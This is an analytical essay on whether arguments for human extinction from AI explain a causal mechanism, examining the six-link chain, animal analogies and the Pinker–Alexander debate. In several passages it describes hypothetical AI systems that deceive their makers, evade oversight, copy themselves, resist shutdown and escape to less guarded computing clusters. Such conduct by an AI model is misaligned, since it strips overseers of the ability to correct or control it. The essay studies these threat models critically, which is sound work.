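# The missing mechanism in AI extinction scenarios, and arguments from gorillas, chimpanzees and chickens

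## What the extinction claim says and what critics say is missing

Human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems more capable than people will cause the death of every human being, either on their own or because someone uses them for that purpose. Since 2023, leading computer scientists, heads of AI companies and some politicians have taken this possibility seriously. Most of the debate is about whether anyone can build such systems and what goals the systems would have. Less attention goes to the sequence of events by which everyone would die. Critics complain that people who warn of extinction rarely describe that sequence, and often offer a comparison with what humans did to other animals instead.

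### A warning in one sentence

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the total at more than 350. That September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament, according to a literature review by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026).

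The Center chose not to explain in the sentence how extinction would come about. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told *The New York Times* that a short text could unite experts who might disagree on specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. The security technologist Bruce Schneier signed, but wrote the same week, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, that he does not think AI poses a risk of human extinction. He had taken the sentence to mean that the danger was roughly of the same order as pandemics and nuclear war. A signature is therefore good evidence that the signer was worried about AI, but not that signers agreed on what would happen.

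### The terms

Extinction means the death of every human. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual study, uses the term literally, so a disaster that killed billions would not count as extinction if anyone survived. An AI takeover means that AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes, whether or not humans survive. Permanent disempowerment means that people stay alive, perhaps in comfort, but lose for good any real influence over their future.

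Public discussion does not separate these outcomes. People in the field guess at "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes some kind of doomsday. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Two people who give different figures may therefore be estimating the probability of different outcomes.

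The argument that AI would be dangerous uses two more terms. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. An AI system is misaligned if it has goals its makers did not intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that defends the extinction claim in its strongest form, expects misalignment by default. Its reason, given in *The Problem* (2025), is that developers "grow" modern AI through training instead of designing it, and cannot verify which goals the training has produced.

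Instrumental convergence is the thesis that most goals give an agent reason to seek resources and avoid being shut down. An agent is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running, keeps its present goals and has more resources. Humans can switch it off or retrain it, and they use land, energy and materials that it could use. So the agent has a reason to push them aside, even if it doesn't hate them. MIRI treats this as close to decisive, and its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments step in aggressively. Sienicki and Sienicki accept the reasoning only as a conditional. They argue that whether a given system seeks power depends on how people build and constrain it.

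### Six links

Grant all of that, and nobody is dead yet. Instrumental convergence supplies a motive. Getting from the motive to extinction takes a causal mechanism, a sequence of steps by which one state of affairs brings about another, with each step explained. For a hostile or indifferent AI the sequence has six links:

1. Someone builds a sufficiently capable system.
2. The system pursues goals that conflict with human survival.
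3. It escapes correction, because its makers fail to notice the problem or cannot retrain it or turn it off.
4. It gains physical means, such as laboratories, factories, weapons or people willing to act for it.
5. It kills nearly everyone.
6. The survivors die too.

If a person uses an obedient AI as a weapon, that person supplies the hostile goal, so the third link is no longer needed, but the last three are unchanged.

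An argument like this needs every step to hold, so the probabilities of the steps multiply, each one estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Six steps at 80% each give about 26%. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that each step also needs its own evidence. For example, proof that AI systems can deceive their makers is not by itself evidence that they could kill people on a remote island.

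The sixth link is the easiest to accept without argument. Human populations are scattered across the globe, depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, and can adapt to some extent when institutions fail. Anyone who claims extinction has to explain why none of that would be enough. Sienicki and Sienicki write F for some hazardous process that AI sets going, and Q for the probability that humanity avoids extinction once F has happened. The probability of extinction given F is then 1 − Q, and the probability of F happening and ending in extinction is P(F) × (1 − Q). They offer no numbers, but suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of an AI catastrophe and, if it happens, a 99% chance that enough people survive to keep the species going. The risk of extinction by that route is one in a thousand, a hundred times smaller than the risk of the catastrophe. A worried person and a relaxed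 one could disagree mostly about Q, and they might not discover this if they only argue about whether AI can escape its makers.

MIRI, which defends the claim, answers the multiplication by arguing that a superintelligence could prepare many kinds of attack at once and would need only one to work. This makes the middle of the argument disjunctive (any one route is enough), so each added route strengthens it. The reply helps a good deal with the fourth and fifth links but less with the sixth, because the superintelligence would have to deal with the survivors whichever route it took.

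Popular accounts are mostly about the first three links. Many open with a machine that becomes conscious and turns on its creators, which, as Sienicki and Sienicki observe, adds assumptions that no mechanism of harm requires. After AI researchers issued new warnings in September 2026, Axios asked "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" Its answer was mostly about a rogue system that evades oversight, copies itself and resists shutdown. On the killing itself, it briefly mentioned biological or chemical weapons, an attack on infrastructure and a concentration of power that brings civilisation down. Axios then listed the abilities AI would still have to improve, all of which belong to the first four links: long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

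MIRI's much longer text also deals mostly with capability and goals. It briefly describes a few ways people might die: the AI takes the air, water and food they need, or removes humans as potential rivals, or builds self-replicating machinery so fast that waste and heat make the Earth uninhabitable within months. The last of these, if it could happen, would also kill any survivors, but the text gives no figures for the heat or the rate of building.

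### Three complaints

Nello Cristianini, professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, raised the objection when the statement came out, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*. He said the signatories had given no hint of which scenario could kill eight billion people, and that it would certainly not be unemployment, misinformation, digital addiction or discrimination. If they saw a specific path, "they should really explain it". He added that the US Senate had twice asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to be specific about his worst case, and that Altman had spoken only of "significant harm to the world". Cristianini could have made up some abstract scenarios himself, but he thought the people who wrote the statement were responsible for providing them.

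Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, asked the same thing a few days later. "I don't understand how it can lead to human extinction," Ng (2023) wrote in *Existential Risk?*, a letter in his newsletter. But he respected Hinton and Bengio, and promised to consult people who were worried. At Halloween, he reported their arguments in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*. Some had told him a bad actor might use AI to make a bioweapon. Others feared AI might wipe people out inadvertently, as people had wiped out other species. He found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific", and thought they amounted to "it could happen".

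This criticism combines three separate complaints that need different answers. Cristianini objects that nobody has offered a scenario, meaning a specific story of how events could unfold, with actors and steps. Writing one would meet that objection, and several people have since done so.

Once a scenario exists, a critic can object that one of its steps would fail. Perhaps the factories could not be built that fast, or the pathogen would miss whole regions. The defender then has to fix that step or find a way around it. Bareis and colleagues make a general criticism of this kind. They read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims, often unsubstantiated, including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points. Their search, from September 2024, excluded the blogs and books that they say dominate the debate, so their finding covers only the academic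 part.

The other complaint is that the extinction claim relies on an analogy instead of a mechanism. Argument by analogy infers that two cases share a further feature because they share some known ones. A *New Scientist* column, *Facing ai extinction* (2023), says that one basic argument "is by analogy" with the species that humans outcompeted for resources. A critic can accept the likeness and still ask how AI would cause extinction. The column also describes a more concrete scenario, in which AI displaces people economically and manipulates them politically. That is the beginning of a mechanism, but it leads more readily to disempowerment than to extinction.

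People can also disagree about which complaint applies to the same argument. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks experts' views on AI risk into premises, compares the investor Marc Andreessen with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. Andreessen holds that the risk arguments have no testable content. The study credits Yudkowsky with a specific, testable scenario in which an AI exploits flaws in people and software, reaches a less guarded computing cluster, and improves itself there until it is smart enough to kill everyone. The scenario is fairly concrete about how the AI escapes but gives no method for the killing, so Andreessen has a point about the fifth and sixth links.

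### Is the demand fair?

Accounts of other hazards routinely explain the mechanism. A large asteroid would throw dust and soot into the upper atmosphere, the sky would darken, plants would stop growing and harvests would fail. Scientists can estimate how big the object has to be, count the ones in nearby orbits, and study the impact of 66 million years ago. Anyone who doubts the danger can challenge a specific number. A known mechanism also shows where to intervene. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA would help a lot if AI could cause extinction through an engineered pathogen, but not if it would do so through nuclear weapons.

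Ng also complained that he could not prove AI won't cause extinction, any more than he could prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens here to destroy us. Those who take the risk seriously reply that the burden of proof falls on those who dismiss it. Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor of IT at Gresham College, asked us in comments to the Science Media Centre to imagine a crowd of superintelligent aliens with internet access. If we cannot prove they would find no way to eliminate us, he argued, it is prudent to treat them as a threat. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) states the principle more carefully in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, arguing that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

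Thomas's version proves too much, because Ng's radio waves example passes the same test. Price's version is sound, but it still needs a reason to put AI above the bar and alien attack below it. One obvious reason is that rich companies are trying to build the dangerous AI. That gives us reason to believe the first link and to examine the other five closely, but it doesn't fill them in.

### Why an answer is hard to give

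No AI has destroyed a species, so there is no record to study. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) compares the situation to climate science in the early twentieth century. Two leading scientists, Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström, reached opposite conclusions about human-made warming because they trusted different toy models. Satisfactory models began to arrive only in the 1950s and 1960s, and Nielsen says AI risk is "still at the toy model stage". The comparison is fair to both camps, because Arrhenius was right long before anyone could show it, but showing it took decades of observation, even though the atmosphere was always available to measure.

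Researchers also can't safely test the whole scenario. MIRI argues that an AI with no real chance to take over is in a fundamentally different situation from one that has the chance, so the only true test could kill us. Researchers can test the early steps on a small scale, for instance by checking whether a model deceives its evaluators, which is probably part of why the writing on those steps is so much more detailed.

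The argument also assumes that the AI is cleverer than the analyst. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that this creates a paradox, because any path to extinction that we can describe in detail is, by definition, one that needs no superhuman intelligence. MIRI likewise says that predicting the specifics is impossible today, and adds that ignorance is no comfort if most of the goals an AI might have would be fatal to us. Defenders therefore don't have to name the exact route, but they could still describe a crude one that would work even if the AI did nothing smarter than what people can already imagine. A single such route, explained all the way to the death of the last survivor, would answer most of the critics.

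A detailed path to extinction would be the most direct argument for the risk, but some defenders would refuse to publish one because a convincing account would itself be dangerous. Nielsen therefore regards the vagueness that irritates critics as "something to celebrate and preserve". Sienicki and Sienicki also withhold operational detail on purpose. The worry is legitimate, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether someone is withholding a dangerous argument or doesn't have one.

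A scenario can describe how people would die without giving a recipe for killing them. Nielsen himself later published one in which a doomsday cult asks a superintelligence for a virus. He described the virus only by its general properties, such as spreading like measles and killing like Ebola, which gives a biologist enough to dispute but far too little to build it. He worked through the obvious objections, including that the AI would refuse and that no such virus could exist. He remarked that a death toll of "only" 50%, 90% or 99% would be small comfort, and would leave humanity open to further deaths from war and failed infrastructure. By then, as he says, he was using "existential risk" loosely, to cover disasters that kill billions as well as those that kill everyone. Even if 99% of people died, about eighty million would survive, and the scenario does not explain how they would die.

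## The comparison with gorillas, chimpanzees and chickens

When asked how AI could cause human extinction, people who warn about it often reply with a comparison. Humans are cleverer than gorillas, and gorillas' survival depends on what humans do. If machines became cleverer than humans, we would be in the gorillas' position. The comparison has probably lasted because it is short and requires no knowledge of computer science. But its versions differ in what happens to the weaker animal, and in most of them that animal does not go extinct.

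### From gorillas to chickens

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used gorillas to introduce his 2014 book on superintelligence. According to the summary of his reasoning in the Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans are dominant because they have better brains. The fate of gorillas therefore depends mostly on people, and the fate of people would depend on a superintelligent machine. Bostrom immediately added that the two cases differ because "we get to make the first move".

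Bostrom's claim is about dependence, and a dependent species can flourish or die out. Discussing the book for the American public radio station WUNC (2014), the physicist Marcelo Gleiser noted that some people poach gorillas while others try to save them, so their survival depends on human goodwill. The New Yorker profile *The Philosopher of Doomsday* describes Bostrom making a bleaker comparison between two primates, one dominating the planet and the other "at the edge of annihilation".

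Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, named the idea the "gorilla problem" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. According to The Next Web, he asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with substantially more intelligent machines. People could lose both and stay alive. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article Russell based on the book and published that October, mentions in one sentence both chimpanzees and other species that "survive only because we deign to allow it" and the species people have already wiped out. Russell did not say which fate to expect for humans.

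The most careful version came a year later in *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo 2020), where Ngo calls it the "second species" argument. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly whatever a person can.) Its four premises are that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, that these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that their goals will be misaligned, and that they will gain control of humanity's future. Ngo claims only that there is a significant chance of this if nobody makes a concerted effort to prevent it. None of the premises includes anyone dying. The outcome is permanent disempowerment, in which humanity becomes the second most powerful "species" on Earth and loses the ability to create a worthwhile future.

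The comparison with chickens comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who told TIME (2023) that AI would get smarter than people and take over, and "if you want to know what that feels like, ask a chicken". The print edition is dated 9 October, but the quotation probably dates from 7 September or earlier, since Jacobs (2023), *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*, introduced the list that includes Hinton's profile on that day. *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’* (Hogg, 2023) reports that Hinton told *60 Minutes* in October that humans would become the second most intelligent beings on the planet. In November he suggested a motive for AI to take over, a subgoal "that helps with almost all goals: get more control", quoted in Rothman (2023), *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built*.

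Hinton used the chicken comparison again in a June 2025 podcast interview that The Singju Post (2025) transcribed. Shortly before, he had started to describe how a superintelligence that wanted to be rid of people might do it. It could make a virus that was "very contagious, very lethal, and very slow", so that everybody would have it before they realised. He then said there were so many possible ways that they were not worth speculating about, and that researchers should work on making sure AI never wants to get rid of people. He made the chicken comparison next, instead of finishing his account of the mechanism.

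### The argument in steps

Nobody quoted above sets out the comparison as a formal argument for extinction. It would need seven steps:

1. Humans are far more intelligent than gorillas, chimpanzees and chickens.
2. Humans control what happens to these animals because humans are more intelligent.
3. Superintelligent AI would exceed humans in the same way.
4. Nothing important about AI would break the connection between intelligence and control.
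5. Therefore AI would control what happens to humans.
6. A species under the control of a more intelligent one dies out.
7. Therefore humans would die out.

Bostrom, Russell and Ngo argue for something like step 5. Concluding that extinction follows also requires step 6, which is plainly false of chickens. A defender could weaken step 6 to "often dies out", but the argument would then depend on how often this happens and what determines whether it does.

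### How philosophers judge an analogy

In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These similarities are real, but nobody had shown that any of them explains why Earth has life, so listing many of them adds little support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses Reid's argument as an example of an analogy that establishes "no more than minimal plausibility".

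In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions, two of which matter here. The features that the two cases share must be causally connected to the feature we want to infer, and the properties that produce that feature in the familiar case must not turn out to be missing from the new one. For example, physicists developed the theory of heat conduction using an analogy with flowing fluid. Hesse held that the analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to how fluids flow.

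Hesse's conditions are a little too strict, since mathematicians reason well by analogy about geometry, where nothing causes anything. Paul Bartha instead requires a clear connection, causal or not, between the known similarities and the further feature in the familiar case. The same kind of connection must also be possible in the new case, with no critical difference to prevent it. Counting similarities does not settle either point. Bartha (2020) also accepts that there is no universal formal logic of analogy, so we have to examine the facts of each case.

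For the animals, that means starting with why they ended up where they are.

### Was it intelligence?

Step 1 is safe enough for this purpose, although people dispute whether intelligence is a single scale. Step 2 is harder to defend. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time humans were rare and posed little threat to gorillas. Individual brains have not improved much since then, but the stock of knowledge that each generation passes on has grown, and later the number of people using it grew too.

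Intelligent people without the right culture can be helpless. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died of hunger and exhaustion at Cooper Creek in central Australia, where the Yandruwandha people had long known how to live. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Burke and Wills were no less intelligent than their hosts, but they lacked local knowledge that no individual could have worked out in a few months.

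Things other than human intelligence have also harmed gorillas. *Comparative genomic analyses provide new insights into evolutionary history*, a genetic study of gorillas, offers a hypothetical history of their numbers over the past 50,000 years. In this history, cooling during the last ice age shrank the forests, and gorilla populations fell as a result. A drier climate later reduced numbers in east Africa again.

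A defender of the comparison can accept nearly all of this. Ngo already says that intelligence matters because it lets humans coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, and he defines the worrying AIs as those that outperform us at the tasks we use to keep control. He also expects copying and cultural learning among many AIs to be important on the way to superintelligence. Software is easy to copy, so one successful system could become a large population far faster than any ape population grew. Hinton was also alarmed by what he saw as an advantage of digital minds over brains, which he explained by noting that people have to pass on what they learn in sentences.

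The objection from culture may therefore make AI look more dangerous, but it changes what the defender has to show. A single brilliant system is in something like Burke's position until it has tools, helpers and supplies, and getting those is the fourth of the six links to extinction. Humans took most of 300,000 years to get them. We can't tell from that history whether software would need a decade or a week, or whether people would let it happen.

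### People build AI

People design AI systems, choose what to train them on, test them and discard the versions they dislike, whereas chickens had no part in making humans. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who uses the second-species argument, acknowledged this difference in a January 2024 essay. He likes to say that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans, and he compares AI to aliens on their way to Earth, but he adds that "we get to build the aliens in question".

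This difference is serious by Hesse's test because it bears on the cause of the animals' trouble. Gorillas do badly because humans want things that are bad for gorillas, and gorillas never had any influence over what humans want. AI developers do influence the goals of the systems they build, and in that respect they are more like poultry breeders than chickens. Breeders started with a jungle bird and selected, over many generations, for an animal that suited them.

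The best reply is that a breeder can see the eggs, whereas AI developers cannot check a system's goals directly. In his conclusion, Ngo expects misaligned goals by default, because human desires are complex and we lack adequate tools for shaping an AI's goals. If he is right, our influence over AI is much less useful than it appears, and step 4 still stands. But the evidence for this has to come from studying how training works, not from facts about gorillas.

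The comparison also doesn't show that an AI would have a motive to harm us. Humans evolved to compete for food and land, so they clear forests where chimpanzees live, and they eat chickens. A computer has no appetite, though it needs electricity, metals and physical space. Russell answers with instrumental convergence, the thesis that systems with very different goals would seek resources as a means to achieve them, which requires no appetite. If that thesis is true, we have reason to worry even if no species had ever harmed another, and if it is false, the comparison with animals doesn't supply the missing motive.

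Hinton has since tried to show that competition shapes AI too. *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he told an audience in New York that humans are nasty to other tribes because of millions of years of competition between warring bands of chimps. He thinks the race between companies to build the smartest AI will also produce beings that are not nice to us. But while bands could gain by killing their neighbours, companies compete mostly by making products that customers will pay for, and few customers want a hostile AI, although armies may be an exception. Hinton's complaint that hardly anybody puts much effort into making AI care about people is more persuasive, and it doesn't depend on the comparison with chimps.

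The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the word "beings". He wrote that researchers who build language models are creating "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of actual beings. He may well be right about inner experience, but his objection does little to weaken step 4, because a system that feels nothing could still take control of a power grid if it were capable enough and had a goal that required it.

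### What happened to each animal

Even if the defender is right about all of this and step 5 is true, we would still need to know what control by something more intelligent would do to us. Gorillas, chimpanzees and chickens have fared very differently under human control. The table gives rounded figures from commonly cited estimates.

| Animal | Situation now | What people wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Chickens | More than 25 billion alive at any time; people slaughter over 70 billion a year | Meat and eggs |
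| Chimpanzees | Endangered; perhaps 170,000 to 300,000 in the wild | Forest land, timber, minerals, meat |
| Gorillas | Both species critically endangered; roughly 300,000, nearly all of them western gorillas | Forest land, timber, minerals, meat |
| Passenger pigeons | Extinct since 1914; billions in the early nineteenth century | Meat and farmland |

All four animals lost control of their future, to the extent that an animal has any. Only the pigeons died out.

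Chickens are the most numerous birds in the world because people find them useful. If a superintelligence treated humans the same way, there would be more of us than ever, living short and miserable lives. Hardly anyone predicts this, and there is little reason to, since it is hard to think of anything a superintelligence would need from living people that a machine could not supply better. Hinton's line about chickens conveys what it is like to be powerless, but chickens are about the worst example to use in a forecast of extinction.

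Chimpanzees and gorillas fit the usual fear better. Loggers, miners and farmers took their forests, hunters shot them for meat, and diseases including Ebola killed many more, though nobody set out to eliminate them. An AI that was indifferent to people might do comparable damage while pursuing something else. But great apes survive, partly because some humans want them to. The mountain gorilla population has grown from a few hundred in the 1980s to about a thousand after decades of work by rangers and vets. An AI might protect people in a similar way if it cared about us even slightly, but it would have no reason to if it didn't care at all, so we would have to know what it values to know which to expect.

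Passenger pigeons are by far the best example for someone defending step 6, in which the survivors of a disaster die out later, yet they rarely appear in this debate. They were once perhaps the most common bird in North America. Commercial hunters slaughtered them at their nesting sites, settlers cut down the woods, and the last known bird died in Cincinnati Zoo. Nobody had to track down every pigeon. The birds nested in enormous colonies, and once the flocks were broken up, the remaining pigeons seem to have bred too poorly to replace themselves. This explanation doesn't transfer easily to people, who can raise children in groups of a few hundred, as many islanders have done.

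Few known bird species have died out under human dominance. Of about 11,000 species, conservationists list fewer than 200 as extinct since 1500, which is under 2%. The list leaves out species that vanished before anyone recorded them, and large animals have fared much worse. Most of the biggest mammals in Australia and the Americas disappeared after people arrived, although researchers still argue about how much of that was due to climate. Many of the species recorded as extinct lived on a single island, as the dodo did. Humans are large and breed slowly, which suggests a higher risk of extinction, but they live nearly everywhere and eat nearly anything. Rats share those last two traits and have survived centuries of human efforts to get rid of them.

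None of this gives a probability for AI, which could be far more powerful relative to us than we are relative to rats. It only shows that someone who takes the comparison literally should expect loss of control nearly every time, and extinction much less often. This fits a textbook guideline, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that an analogy is more plausible when its conclusion is weaker. Loss of control is the weaker conclusion because extinction includes it.

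### "It was only an illustration"

Defenders of the comparison can reply that this criticism treats a figure of speech as a proof. Carlsmith calls the argument "very far from airtight logic". He likes it as an intuition pump, a quick story that brings out a judgement, for when he has only two sentences to explain the risk. That is a respectable use of analogy. Darwin compared natural selection to the breeding of domestic animals, and wrote in 1860 that the comparison made his hypothesis probable "in some very slight degree". For further support, he asked whether the hypothesis explained a large number of facts.

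A slightly stronger version treats the animals as an existence proof, a single case that shows something is possible. They show that a species can lose control of its future to a more capable one that neither hates it nor has any plan for it, and the passenger pigeons show that a species can also die out this way. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks harm on this scale requires malice, but it doesn't settle whether software can do what humans did.

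Both replies work, but they limit what the comparison can show. If it shows only that the idea is worth considering, it cannot also support a high estimate of the danger. Hinton seems to accept this. In the 2025 interview he said that he often puts the chance of AI wiping us out at 10 to 20%, called the figure "just gut", and admitted that he does not know how to estimate it.

### Could a chimpanzee have seen it coming?

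Another reply is that it is unreasonable to demand a mechanism. If chimpanzees 100,000 years ago had wondered whether humans were dangerous, they could not have described chainsaws, rifles or a market for tropical timber. They would have been wrong to feel safe just because they could not give a detailed scenario. On this view, humans facing superintelligence are in the same position. Hinton comes close to saying so when he remarks that people are not used to thinking about things smarter than themselves, and Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point using chess.

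The story shows that a missing mechanism is weak evidence of safety. But the same argument could excuse a lack of detail in any other claim about superintelligence, such as that AI will make everybody immortal, or that it will lose interest in Earth and leave.

A little arithmetic shows how much the reply can do. Call E the fact that nobody has described a convincing route to extinction. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a real route exists after learning E are the odds before, multiplied by

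P(E | a route exists) / P(E | no route exists).

If humans are as ignorant as the chimpanzees, nobody would have described a route in either case. Both probabilities are about 1, so the ratio is 1 and a person who started at 10% stays at 10%. The reply can therefore stop E from lowering the estimate, but it can't raise the estimate. If humans are better placed than chimpanzees, and had an even chance of describing a real route by now, the ratio is about one half and the 10% falls to roughly 5%.

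Humans do seem better placed. They know a good deal of physics and biology, including how diseases spread and how much energy it takes to heat an ocean. A superintelligence would surely find things they have missed, but much of what they know would still hold.

The chimpanzees also knew more than the comparison suggests. They could not have understood the tools humans would use, but they kill members of neighbouring groups and depend on fruit trees. A chimpanzee that could talk might have predicted that humans would take the trees and kill chimpanzees for food, and this crude prediction covers most of what happened. Humans likewise know how a human body can die: from lack of air, water, food or warmth, or from infection, poison or injury. A defender of an AI extinction scenario could use these to describe at least a crude route to extinction.

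### Babies, tigers and Neanderthals

Hinton also uses a comparison with the opposite outcome. The journalist Ben Lazarus describes him asking for examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. Hinton gave one himself in the 2025 interview, about a minute after he mentioned the chicken. Mothers are smarter than babies, but the baby is in control because the mother cannot bear the sound of its crying. "Evolution put a lot of work into that," he said.

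The mother and baby are a counterexample to step 2 if that step is a general law, because greater intelligence brings control only when the more intelligent party wants to use it that way. As a prediction about AI, though, the baby analogy fails Bartha's test as badly as the chicken analogy does. Mothers care because natural selection favoured parents whose children survived, and nothing similar has happened between AI systems and people. Hinton knows this, so he proposes that companies build "maternal instincts" into AI. He is using the mother's care for her baby as a goal for engineers, and nobody has shown how to reach it.

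Hinton also uses other comparisons. In one, AI today is a cuddly tiger cub, and its owner needs to be sure that it won't want to kill when it grows up. Hinton introduces this by telling his interviewer to forget about intelligence and think about strength, so the comparison leaves out the feature that the gorilla comparison was about. The danger it describes is also the death of one owner, and tigers are the species at risk of extinction. In another comparison, a dim chief executive believes he is in charge while a brilliant assistant makes everything work. This goes well until she asks why the company needs him. He could lose his job as a result and still live a long life.

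Neanderthals seem the most relevant comparison, because they were intelligent, made tools, lived alongside modern humans and, unlike chickens, disappeared, about 40,000 years ago. But their brains were as large as ours, and nobody has established that they were less intelligent. They also interbred with modern humans, and most people whose ancestors come from outside Africa carry a little Neanderthal DNA. Researchers still dispute how much of their disappearance was due to competition, disease, a changing climate or their own small numbers. The comparison therefore doesn't meet Hesse's causal condition, which requires a known connection between the shared features and the outcome.

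With this many comparisons available, it is easy to decide how worried to be and then pick an animal to match. We can avoid this by asking what decided each outcome. Chickens multiplied because people had a use for them, and gorillas, though endangered, survive because some people like them. Passenger pigeons died out because hunters had no reason to stop and the survivors could not breed. To tell which comparison fits us, we would need to know what a superintelligence wanted, whether it had any use or affection for people, and what it could physically do to them. Anyone who knew all that could describe the danger directly, without comparing us to animals.

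## Pinker and Alexander on whether greater intelligence brings greater power

What a superintelligence could physically do to people depends on how much power intelligence brings. Most extinction arguments assume that it brings a great deal. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks this assumption rests on a muddled idea of intelligence. In the autumn of 2026 he argued about it publicly with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who takes the risk of extinction seriously.

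On 20 September Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a debate "anywhere, anytime", and complained that Pinker had been calling worried people paranoid. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, writing that debates are a spectator sport that rewards zingers. He apologised for any offence but stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, beginning with the one in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips uses human bodies as raw material. He also listed his arguments, the first of which was about intelligence. Alexander (2026) answered them in order on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*.

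### A mechanism or an amount

Pinker argues that proponents of extinction scenarios treat intelligence as an amount of power. They imagine a scale that runs from animals through dull people, clever people and AI to a superintelligence that knows everything. Pinker holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

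Pinker had made this argument at more length in June 2022, in an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which Aaronson (2022) published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* Pinker defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". By this definition, a strategy that is clever for a basketball team trying to win is stupid for one trying to lose. Pinker inferred that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and that AI would never produce an all-powerful superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets".

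The definition is fine, but the inference is weak, because one mechanism can serve many goals. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic asking why anyone would build one machine to play music, order food and do hard sums, all of which computers now do. Pinker remarked in 2022 that nobody used GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to answer email or write a legal brief. People now use its successors for both, and for writing software, so "gadget" is no longer a good description.

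The part about observation and experiment holds up much better, and Alexander's reply mostly concerns the other part.

### The record of the GPT models

Alexander says he doesn't need a theory of intelligence. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the models will pass humans. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good argument that it will do so at any particular point, such as just below human ability.

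Pinker's own forecasts support Alexander's case. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had been collecting silly mistakes by GPT-2 and GPT-3, which could not reliably count the trophies on a table after someone put down two and then added one. Alexander predicted that bigger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker replied, "Perhaps, though I doubt it". GPT-4 could count the trophies, and by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Pinker also wrote in 2022 that AI was "years if not decades" from driving better than people. Four years later the driverless taxi company Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune.

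Pinker added in 2022 that even if later models avoided the blunders, this would not show they were approaching general intelligence. The trophies therefore don't refute his view of what intelligence is, but they do make it less useful. His claim that every system solves some problems and not others is compatible with almost any result unless he says beforehand which problems the machines will fail to solve, and when he has done so he has mostly been wrong.

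Pinker also complains that people who fear AI build a chain of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another", as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). Alexander's argument largely avoids this complaint because it is short and assumes very little. But his forecast that GPT-9 or some later model will be smarter than people supports only the first of the six links to extinction, that someone builds a sufficiently capable system.

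### What the animal studies measured

Alexander goes on to defend the scale itself. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. They usually extract it with a calculation that finds the weighted sum of test scores capturing as much of the variation between people as possible. Suppose there are ten tests and every pair of them correlates at 0.3, which is modest. The common factor then accounts for

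(1 + 9 × 0.3) / 10 = 37%

of the variation. Weak correlations are therefore enough to produce a respectable general factor, and the calculation doesn't explain why the scores go together.

Pinker has long defended *g* as a measure of differences between people. In the 2022 exchange, he compared it to a magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a powerful engine is likely to have good suspension and a good sound system too, but knowing this doesn't help anyone understand engines or design a "supervehicle". Alexander replied that *g* isn't unique to humans. He said psychologists have found something like it in rats, and he cited two studies that compare species.

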